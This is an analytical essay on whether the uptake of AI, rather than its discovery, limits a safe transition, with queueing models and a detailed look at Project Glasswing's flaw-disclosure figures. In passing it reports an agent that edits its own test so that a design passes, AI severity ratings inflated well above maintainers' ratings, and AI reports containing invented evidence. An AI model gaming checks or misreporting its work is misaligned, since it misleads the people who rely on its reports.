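# AI capability and the speed of adoption: is uptake the limit on a safe transition?

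## What the claim says and where it comes from

In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an update on a programme in which it and about fifty partner organisations use an AI model to search important software for security flaws. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), software security used to be limited by how quickly flaws could be found, but is now limited by the work that follows: confirming that a flaw is real, telling the program's maintainers, and writing and distributing a repair.

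Some researchers and companies make a similar claim about AI as a whole. They argue that new capabilities arrive faster than hospitals, ministries, software teams and courts can deal with them, so a safe transition to advanced AI depends mainly on how quickly people put existing knowledge to use. Others argue that some of the necessary knowledge does not exist yet, so faster uptake would not be enough. Anthropic's update contains support for both views. In it, Anthropic also said that no company, itself included, had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

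Discovery means finding something new, such as a capability, a software flaw, a treatment or a safety method. Release means making a capability or a fix available to people outside the group that produced it. Adoption means people or organisations start using it, and diffusion is the spread of that use through a population. Absorption capacity is how much change an institution can check, approve and put into use in a given time. A software company can discover a flaw on Monday and release a fix on Friday, but some of its customers may still run the old version a year later because they have only two technicians and a long queue of other work.

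Society has a lot of new AI capability to absorb. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and more than a billion people use AI. Mathematics has moved faster than many specialists expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Methods for monitoring such systems and keeping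 them to their developers' intentions remain imperfect.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1922 the US sociologist William F. Ogburn called this general complaint cultural lag. He separated the material part of a culture (machines, factories, forests, houses) from the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it. The material part usually changes first, and until the rest catches up, a society lives with what he called maladjustment. His main test case was industrial accidents. Powered machinery injured large numbers of US workers while their legal remedy was still to sue their employers, and in Illinois only a little over half of those who received compensation got it within two years. Laws that made payment nearly automatic came later.

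Ogburn tried to measure such lags by dating two events, the change in conditions and the adjustment to it. For US forestry he put the lag at a quarter of a century or more. He could date the start of conservation policy from congresses and government decisions, but he had to judge when the country should have started. Anyone who now calls an institution "too slow" makes the same kind of judgement. Ogburn did not think that technology always leads. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* gives his example of early Buddhist India, where religion drove change in other areas of life. He also allowed that a society might prepare its adjustment in advance, though only with a great deal of planning and foresight.

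In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described a difficulty that quicker institutions alone would not remove. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling quote his formulation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, attributes the loss of control to groups that form around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. People therefore learn what a technology does by adopting it, but adoption also reduces their freedom to act on what they learn.

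Collingridge thought some control was still possible. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error, and preferring decisions that people can later correct, a property he called corrigibility. Bengio and colleagues describe a present-day form of his problem in their safety report, where they call it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on AI may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

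In a 1990 article on individual firms, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a company that does its own research also gets better at using other people's. The ability also accumulates, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice what it has missed. The same applies to protective knowledge. A hospital without security engineers can do little with a report on a flaw in its systems, however good or prompt the report is.

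Legal scholars, notably Gary Marchant, use the phrase "pacing problem" for the gap between the speed of technical change and the speed of legislation, regulation and court decisions. Some of that slowness is deliberate, because consultation and appeal protect people from hasty or arbitrary rules. A legislature that removed the delay would lose some of that protection.

### AI as normal technology

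The fullest recent statement of the slow-adoption view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to have effects on that scale over decades.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI's path into society into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, sometimes with changes to company structures, norms and laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs each stage with a measure: benchmarks for methods, studies of how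 much a product helps its users, surveys of early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation that comes last. A model that passes the bar exam has improved its benchmark score, but this doesn't show that lawyers work differently as a result, since, as he puts it, lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes have serious consequences. They first list about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, for example in criminal justice, insurance and child protection. They report that most of these systems still use simple statistical models that are decades old. One reason is that testers find it hard to anticipate every situation a complex model will meet in use. Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening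 reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in effect it relied partly on doctors having already suspected an infection.

Another reason is that developers often have to learn from real-world use, which can be dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman chess within hours because it could play against itself at no risk to anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because each expansion of the trials could have killed people. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector and sometimes in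 each firm. Where progress requires experiments on people, as with drugs or economic policy, Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies will limit the pace and are right to. They also cite rules such as the US regulation of medical devices and the EU's AI Act, and the long delay in electrifying factories as a precedent.

The evidence is uneven. The list of fifty shows that institutions did not take up complex models, but not that they would have gained by doing so. An agency may keep a simple formula because the complicated one predicts only slightly better. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask for more empirical work on the lag and its causes. Some of their remarks on capability are also out of date. In April 2025 they judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest, which would be hard to maintain now that agents complete day-long tasks.

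Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that they predict slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They also distinguish deployment, called release above, from diffusion. Their example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after the models' release, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. An O'Reilly interview with Narayanan gives that figure for the free service and under 7 percent for paying customers. These figures are from 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor note in the guide that use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. Part of the delay therefore came from the product's design, and the company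 could remove it with an update.

The guide also separates two arguments that readers had merged. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can keep control of AI systems through monitoring, restricted access and similar engineering, without first working out how to give those systems the right aims. A reader can accept either argument and reject the other. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

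Others expect AI to transform economies and governments within a few years. The best-known statement of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before the Princeton essay. In it, AI systems take over AI research, and a company builds superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) largely inside its own laboratory. Steve Newman's commentary *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the disagreement to where progress comes from. People who forecast slow change assume that each advance must wait for lessons from use in the world, while those who expect speed think that skills learned in the laboratory, above all programming, may carry over to everything else. They can also argue that bold start-ups and lightly regulated countries would adopt AI first and outcompete the cautious, and that capable AI may help to spread itself. Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND advise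 decision-makers not to assume that the long delays of past technologies will recur. Early in 2026 they noted that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading laboratories, expected human-level general AI within one to four years.

Some of the disagreement arises because people are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts have changed a lot since then, and the answers depended heavily on wording. Still, the 69-year gap suggests that even AI specialists expected a long delay between a capability and its use.

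### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that adoption is the limit may mean any of the following:

- Protective measures spread too slowly.
- Benefits spread too slowly.
- Risky uses spread slowly, and the delay gives society time to prepare.

These are compatible, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and they call for different policies.

Glasswing, by contrast, concerns the spread of protection. Anthropic describes a lag between finding a flaw, creating a fix and installing it widely. Attackers can exploit the flaw during that lag, and Anthropic warns that capable models make such attacks cheaper and quicker. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that slow diffusion doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations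 to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore rests on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, a system's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They want public investment in AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which currently lack the staff to defend themselves.

Complaints about slow benefits mostly concern economics and public administration. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the gains from AI will not arrive automatically and that regulation can help as well as hinder. Small drones in the United States, for instance, spread quickly once the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. A country that is slow to realize the gains from AI misses out on income, convenience and perhaps better medical care. Those losses can be large without making the transition more dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor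 worry that government agencies that fall too far behind will lose public trust.

The hope that delay will allow time for a safe transition depends on how organisations come to trust AI systems. The argument is that a system will have to perform reliably in smaller tasks before anyone gives it authority over consequential decisions. A robot that breaks traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, for example, would not be trusted with further tasks. This is plausible where the organisation that takes the risk also bears the consequences of failure and can see what caused it. The 2025 essay gives social media as a counterexample. Researchers could not easily attribute harms to recommendation algorithms, competition pushed companies to rely on them more heavily, and regulators were slow to act. Risky uses can therefore spread quickly when the harm falls on other people or is hard to trace.

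Delay can thus be a danger or a safeguard, depending on what people are slow to adopt. Protective adoption is uptake that lowers risk, such as installing a security fix. Risk-bearing adoption is uptake that raises exposure to harm, such as giving an untested system authority over patients or money. A hospital could use one AI model in both ways. Using it to look for flaws in the hospital's own network, with suitable limits on access, reduces exposure. Letting it change prescriptions without review adds a new risk, and a year of hesitation and testing first might be worthwhile.

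Figures for "AI adoption" usually mix the two. An American Medical Association survey found that most US doctors use AI, but as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, that total includes transcribing dictated notes, so it can overstate how much risk doctors are taking. Only about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, against 11 percent the year before. Even that use can be protective if the chatbot catches a doctor's error, or risk-bearing if the doctor stops checking.

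Some steps carry both kinds of risk. A security update fixes a flaw but may break a program that a hospital ward depends on, so careful organisations test updates before installing them. During the test, the hospital is safer from a faulty update but still open to attack by anyone who knows about the flaw.

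## How to tell which stage sets the pace

A hospital that wants to shorten its exposure to attack could hire technicians, buy a better test system or press its suppliers for earlier repairs. Some of these would help and others would waste money, depending on which stage is holding up the rest. That stage is the binding constraint, the only stage whose improvement would improve the final result. People who say that adoption limits a safe transition are claiming that adoption is the binding constraint, and a few simple tools from engineering, statistics and economics help to check that claim.

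### Rates and backlogs

Suppose researchers find 100 flaws a month in a group of programs, but the maintainers can repair only 20. The programs then receive 20 repairs a month, because the long-run output of a chain of stages equals the rate of its slowest stage. If an AI model doubled discovery to 200 flaws a month, repairs would stay at 20 a month, whereas doubling the maintainers' capacity would raise them to 40.

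The backlog is the work that has arrived and still awaits handling. As long as there is one, it changes at the rate

dB/dt = a − h

where B is the number of items waiting, a is the number that arrive each month and h is the number that the maintainers handle. In the example the backlog grows by 80 a month at first, and by 180 once discovery has doubled.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives a similar condition for AI agents that propose changes to computer chips faster than engineers can check them. The monthly workload is the number of proposals times the share that go forward to checking times the average work per check. Divided by the number of checkers, it has to stay below one. If five software maintainers each need a quarter of a month per repair, 100 reports a month give 100 × 0.25 / 5 = 5, or five times the work they can do. To keep up, they could hire more than twenty colleagues,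 find a quicker way to make repairs, or take on fewer than one report in five. Wang recommends quick filters to decide which proposals get a time-consuming check, provided that no filter replaces a mandatory final one. Filtering is riskier in software security, because an ignored flaw stays in the program, whereas a rejected chip design does no harm.

Little's law states that if a queue is stable over the long run, the average number of items in it equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, or L = λW. If a team receives 20 reports a month and has 60 in hand on average, a report therefore spends an average of three months with the team. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) points out that the formula holds whatever order people handle the items in, and that it also holds for each class of item separately. A team can therefore deal with urgent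 flaws within a week while the rest wait for months.

The formula needs more care when a queue keeps growing. If the queue in the example starts empty, with 100 arrivals and 20 repairs a month, 960 flaws are waiting after a year. The average over the year was 480, so the formula gives an average wait of 4.8 months. That is correct for the waiting that took place during the year, but a flaw that arrives on the last day will wait 48 months if the maintainers work in order of arrival and at the same pace. Little stresses that over a finite period the law measures what has happened and does not forecast.

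Long queues can also slow the work itself. Little describes a load test on a computer server in 2010, in which response times rose gently until the load reached about 18 requests a second. Beyond that point the server in effect dropped further requests, which Little attributes to the capacity it was using to keep track of the queue. Similarly, maintainers who spend their mornings sorting duplicate reports have less time for repairs, so faster discovery could reduce the number of repairs they make.

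### Total delay

A process can have a high output and still take a long time. A five-year drug trial doesn't have to limit the number of new drugs per year, since companies can run many trials at once, but every patient who needs one of those drugs still waits five years. For a single urgent problem, the total time from start to finish matters more than the rate of output.

Suppose that a treatment takes ten years to get from the start of research to ordinary use, and that discovery accounts for two of them. Instant discovery would leave eight years, which is a speed-up of 10/8, or 1.25. The general formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

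speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the improved stage took, and s is how many times faster that stage has become. When f is 0.2, making the stage 20 times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1.235, as Wang calculates for a hypothetical chip project. That is close to the ceiling of 1.25, which would be reached only if the stage took no time at all. Halving the other eight years of the drug's path would give an overall speed-up of 1.67.

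When stages run strictly one after another, a month saved at any stage is a month saved overall, so no single stage sets the pace as the maintainers did. The longest stages offer the most time to save. Cryptographers add up delays in a similar way when they use Mosca's inequality to judge whether secrets will need protection for longer than their encryption will last.

Stages often overlap, which changes how much time a faster stage saves. Wang notes that a faster design tool may save no time if its output was already waiting for a scheduled review. To find out whether speeding up a step would save time, a researcher needs each step's start and end times and a record of which steps had to wait for others.

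Amdahl's law also doesn't explain why the remaining stages take as long as they do. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman uses the law to argue that the pace of research depends on legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review, and that AI currently improves almost none of these. Some delays are easier to shorten than others. A university could decide to simplify its agreements, but a trial that has to observe patients for five years can't finish sooner.

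The shares can change too. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who direct AI agents. They have to specify what they want, check the output and correct mistakes. Liang assumes that a fixed fraction of the decisions in a task is new to the agent and needs human input. In simulations with that fraction at 30 percent, a more capable agent that caught most of its own errors cut the human effort per decision by more than half. A task twice as long still took about twice the human effort, though Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumptions.

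Liang also concluded that AI would not speed up research at the frontier. That is hard to maintain now that AI has solved long-open problems in mathematics. Mathematics fits an exception that Liang allows for, because a computer can check a formal proof, which removes most of the human checking. An estimate of how much of a job is checking may be out of date within a year.

### Cases that never close

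An average delay can mislead badly when it leaves out cases that never finish. Suppose 100 hospitals need the same security update. Sixty install it after 10 days, twenty after 90 days, and twenty never do. The average delay among the hospitals that installed it is 30 days. If the twenty slow hospitals never installed it either, the average would fall to 10 days, even though the number of hospitals still open to attack would double from 20 to 40.

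A survival curve, which plots the share of cases still unresolved against the time since they appeared, avoids this mistake. For the first group of hospitals, the curve starts at 100 percent, drops to 40 on day 10 and to 20 on day 90, and then stays flat. For the second group, it stays flat at 40. Security researchers draw these curves for software patches.

The hazard rate is the proportion of open cases that close per unit of time. If R(t) is the share of all cases still open at time t, the hazard rate is −(dR/dt)/R. If a tenth of the remaining cases close each month, about 28 percent of the original cases are still open after a year.

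A hazard can fall over time even when interest isn't fading. Suppose that half of a group of hospitals each have a 50 percent chance of installing an update in any month, and the other half each have a 5 percent chance. In the first month, 27.5 percent of the group install it. By the seventh month, only about 6 percent of those remaining do, although no hospital has changed its behaviour. The rate falls because nearly all the quick hospitals have finished and most of those left are slow. A reminder to everyone would probably achieve little here, but sending technicians to the slow hospitals might achieve a lot.

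Studies also end before all cases have closed. If researchers stop watching after 60 days, they know only that the remaining hospitals take longer than that, and statisticians call these observations censored. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, includes each case for as long as researchers observe it. Each time cases close, researchers calculate the fraction of observed cases that stayed open, then multiply these fractions together. In the first group of hospitals, 60 of 100 installed the update on day 10 and 20 of the remaining 40 on day 90, so the estimated share still open is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. If ten of the 40 had left the study in between, and half of the other 30 had installed the update on day 90, the estimate would still be 20 percent. The method assumes that the hospitals that left resemble those that stayed. Wang proposes a similar rule for chip design: researchers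 must count a change that nobody accepts within the allotted budget as censored or failed, not drop it from the results.

### Two curves and the gap between them

Ogburn measured cultural lag by dating two events, which is difficult when technology and institutions both change gradually. Researchers can instead draw two S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. One shows the spread of the technology and the other shows the coverage of the rules. The area between them reflects both the size of the gap and how long it lasts.

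In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, Kim (2026) builds a model of this kind, the Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model, using dates from the EU's AI Act. Time t is measured in years from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act entered into force 1.67 years after the launch, and its general application was due two years later. Kim treats the first date as 10 percent coverage and the second as 90 percent. The technology curve is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1))), with a growth rate based on an estimate that the computing power used to train AI doubles every six months. Kim then adds up the gap between technology and the rules whenever technology is ahead, and compares starting the rules earlier with rolling them out faster.

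| Scenario | Start of rollout (years) | Length of rollout (years) | Midpoint (years) | 90% coverage (years) | Cut in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the AI Act | 1.67 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.67 | – |
| Start one year earlier | 0.67 | 2 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 64.2% |
| Halve the rollout | 1.67 | 1 | 2.17 | 2.67 | 30.3% |

Kim concludes that starting early is about twice as effective as speeding up enforcement, and suggests that governments issue preliminary guidelines rather than wait for a flawless law. But the two-to-one ratio follows from Kim's definition of the midpoint of the rules curve as the start plus half the rollout. Starting a year sooner therefore moves the midpoint a year earlier, while shortening the rollout by a year moves it only six months earlier.

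The simulation adds little to this. The area between two S-curves is roughly the distance between their midpoints, which is 1.67 years in the baseline. Shortening that distance by one year removes 60 percent of it, and shortening it by half a year removes 30 percent, so simple division nearly reproduces the published results. If the measure were the date of 90 percent coverage instead of this area, the two policies would be equally good, since both reach it after 2.67 years.

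Kim also counts every month without rules as harm, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and a bad rule reduces the total as much as a good one. Kim includes no penalty for writing rules before people understand the technology, which was half of Collingridge's dilemma.

The technology curve also limits the model's use in the argument about adoption, because it treats growth in computing power as growth in AI's effects on society. Kim includes a coefficient for the friction that slows adoption, but sets it to 1, meaning no friction, to simulate the greatest possible pressure. On that curve, the technology reaches half of its final level one year after ChatGPT's launch and 94 percent after three. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, which would make the curve much flatter and might eliminate the gap. Kim says that the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not precise predictions.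 They cannot settle whether institutions or technology set the pace, because the answer depends on the curves Kim chose.

### Testing for a binding constraint

Economists who advise developing countries have a similar problem, since a government usually has many faults to correct and can manage only a few reforms. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advise governments to look for the reform with the largest direct effect, which may not be the one that removes the biggest distortion. For instance, a country might gain almost nothing from abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing if its firms don't want to invest.

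They also show that correcting only one fault can make matters worse. If a tariff already shelters an industry that has grown too large, cheaper imported parts will make it grow further. Similarly, publishing software flaws faster than anyone can repair them could help attackers more than defenders.

*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) lists four signs that a shortage of skills is holding an economy back, adapted from earlier work by Hausmann and others. Employers pay a high premium for the skills, investment or growth changes when the supply of skills does, firms try to get around the shortage, and businesses that need few of the skills do better than those that need many. In software, such signs would include high pay for maintainers and customers writing their own fixes.

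The most direct of the four ways to tell is to look at what happens when the supply changes. Santos and Hani compare Ghana and Thailand, which both greatly expanded schooling after 1970. By 2005 Ghana was slightly ahead in schooling, but its income per head had stagnated while Thailand's had boomed. More schooling was evidently not enough for Ghana, though the two countries differed in many other ways.

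For AI, the test is whether the outcome improved when one stage sped up and the others did not. *CLOPS* (2026), a paper on measuring the speed of quantum computers, contains an unusually clear example. Between March and November 2025, engineers improved one system's software while its hardware stayed essentially the same. The system's speed rose from 250,000 to 330,000 layers of operations per second, so the software had been holding it back. The hardware's ceiling was about 365,000, however, so by November even perfect software could have added only about a tenth more, and the hardware had become the natural thing to improve. The limiting stage changes as people improve it, so a finding about which stage sets the pace applies to a particular time.

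A negative result can also be misleading, because two stages may be equally slow. If maintainers can repair 20 flaws a month and customers can install 20 repairs a month, doubling only one of those rates won't increase the number of repairs installed. A researcher who tested each change separately might conclude that neither stage mattered, when both had to speed up together.

The standard of checking has to stay the same during the test. Checking takes time because errors accumulate. By Liang's arithmetic, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 independent steps without error only about 37 percent of the time. Wang warns of an agent that repairs its own test until its design passes. An organisation that dropped the check would look faster but might be less safe. Economists have modelled how quickly a society should adopt a technology when haste carries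 such risks. Wang proposes an experiment that uses matched tasks and identical acceptance rules, speeds up only the generation of designs, and records when each step happens. Wang also wants researchers to report the defects that a separate, protected evaluation finds and the human effort involved.

The outcome measured has to be one that matters for safety. A hospital may take three years to adopt an AI scheduling tool and two weeks to install an urgent security fix, but if attackers are already using the flaw it repairs, the two-week delay matters more for safety. The number of patches issued or rules passed can rise while break-ins and injuries stay the same, so a fall in the harm itself is better evidence. For dangers that have not yet caused harm, researchers have to use a substitute, such as the share of machines still open to a known attack.

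## From a discovered software flaw to a written fix

The maintainers in the earlier example received 100 reports of flaws a month and could repair 20. Project Glasswing provides real figures for the same kind of queue. Anthropic has used its models to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which much of the internet relies on. It publishes running totals of how many suspected flaws have reached each stage toward a released fix.

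### The path of one flaw

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the flaw, that an attacker could have used it to pass off a fake bank website as the real one, and that a patch now existed.

The model first records a possible flaw, called a candidate. A researcher at one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it. If the flaw is real, the researcher judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the program's maintainers.

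The maintainers have to repeat some of this work because they know things that an outsider may not. They might know, for example, that the faulty code never runs in practice, or that the program doesn't have to withstand that kind of misuse. If they accept the report, they write a fix, test it and release it. They may also publish an advisory, often with a number from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a flaw rated high or critical, the top two of four severity grades, at two weeks.

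Many maintainers are volunteers. Catanzaro (2026), in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, describes the burden AI-generated reports place on the developers of GNOME, a desktop system for Linux. Most reports are now fairly good, but they tend to be far too long and often exaggerate the danger, and a few contain invented evidence. Even a report that includes a fix creates work, because someone has to review the fix. Catanzaro still wants GNOME projects to accept such reports, and criticises those that ban them, because attackers can run the same scans.

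Meanwhile, the finder usually keeps the flaw secret under a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes out sooner. The secrecy gives users time to update, and the deadline gives maintainers a reason to act on the report.

### Glasswing's totals

By 22 May 2026 the search had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones, found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real, and agreed with the serious rating for 1,094. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Another 827 had not yet been reported, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

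Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. If the first reason had been the main one, most of the early reports should have led to fixes by the autumn.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* lists the May totals for flaws of every severity (Coopersmith, 2026) and the November totals (Anthropic, 2026).

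| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a released fix | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws without one | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Each month between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports and released about 100 fixes. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports that remained in November, even if no more arrived. Some of those reports are mistaken, and maintainers will decline to act on others, so the actual workload is smaller.

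The two-week average covers only flaws that have been fixed, so it gives a very different impression. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of the reports made by that date would still have been open more than five months later, though some of those would have been duplicates or mistakes.

Human review and fixing by maintainers are both slow. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws by November, about one in six, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Review does limit the number of reviewed reports, but the evidence suggests that maintainers limit the number of fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September, so fixes had arrived at roughly 100 a month both before and after that date. Over the two months after that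 date, the number of reported flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings and their status, more than doubled without visibly speeding up the fixes. Two months is a short time, though, and some fixes for those reports may still be on their way.

### The dispute over the figures

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws and is the programme's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 candidates with the 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, only 15 more than in September. The ledger also contained about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Garrity asks how Anthropic could still claim that 94.2 percent of its findings were valid. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds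 that 4,866 flaws in the ledger had been reported but were still open.

The ledger's count of 217 fixed flaws is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's numbers with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws with a released fix. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. The dashboard total rose by about 200 between September and November, so the ledger's increase of 15 mostly reflects how Anthropic maintains it. VulnCheck also found 442 published flaws that it could trace to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed.

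Maintainers had fixed 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported. This rate is low, but it is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping than the 0.6 percent found by dividing 217 by 37,966, because maintainers had never heard of most of those 37,966 candidates.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a flaw that Anthropic had logged twice, while an entry for a flaw that was already known counts as withdrawn. Garrity instead treats the surge in duplicates as a sign that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The duplicates did some harm, because Anthropic discovered that it had already sent many of them to maintainers, who had to recognise the repetition. Other people do find some of the same flaws, and in September Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

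The 94.2 percent applies only to the candidates that security firms reviewed. By Anthropic's definition, it includes duplicates and real faults that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it overstates how many reports are useful to them. Results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he has reported on, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still awaiting assessment. Cornelißen recounts that in May, hours of checking reduced five "confirmed" findings in curl to one minor flaw.

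One project out of 680 is too little evidence for a conclusion, but the severity ratings suggest a wider problem. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Inflated ratings are harmful when the queue is long, because maintainers use them to decide what to read first.

The programme's partner companies, such as Microsoft and Cisco, search their own software and may patch it quietly. Cornelißen notes that the public totals include none of this work. The total number of fixes is therefore higher than the dashboard shows, by an unknown amount.

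VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws, and doubts that the rest are of much use to them. The low count could also mean that private reporting worked, since its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers learn about them.

### Owners and volunteers

Organisations that repair their own code have moved much faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the earlier model discovered 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity.

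Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. By about the same time, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic has since said it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

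These totals can't be compared precisely because they don't show how many flaws the companies found but didn't fix, and many of the 2,100 may have been trivial. But the gap is large enough that differences in counting are unlikely to explain all of it.

Anthropic attributes much of it to ownership. A company that scans its own code doesn't have to find the right person to contact, persuade a stranger that the flaw is real or agree on a publication date. Its engineers know the code and can release the repair themselves. In open-source work, the finder and the fixer usually belong to different organisations, so the finder can't release the repair.

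Whether maintainers are paid probably matters too. Firefox is open source, so public code is not the obstacle. Mozilla employs engineers and can take them off other work when hundreds of reports arrive, whereas a volunteer with a day job has only evenings and weekends. By November, more than a quarter of Anthropic's reports still had no reply from maintainers.

Trust affects how long each report takes to handle. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, calls the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling". He says in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) that Anthropic's reports are as good as those his team gets from people, and sometimes better. If a report includes a working demonstration of the flaw, an engineer can confirm it immediately. Some maintainers trust the model enough to ask for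 its findings without outside review. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone directly to maintainers, at least some of them on request.

The maintainers of curl, by contrast, have started to ration their attention. Since 26 October they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, so these flaws are public as soon as they are reported. The maintainers made the change because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

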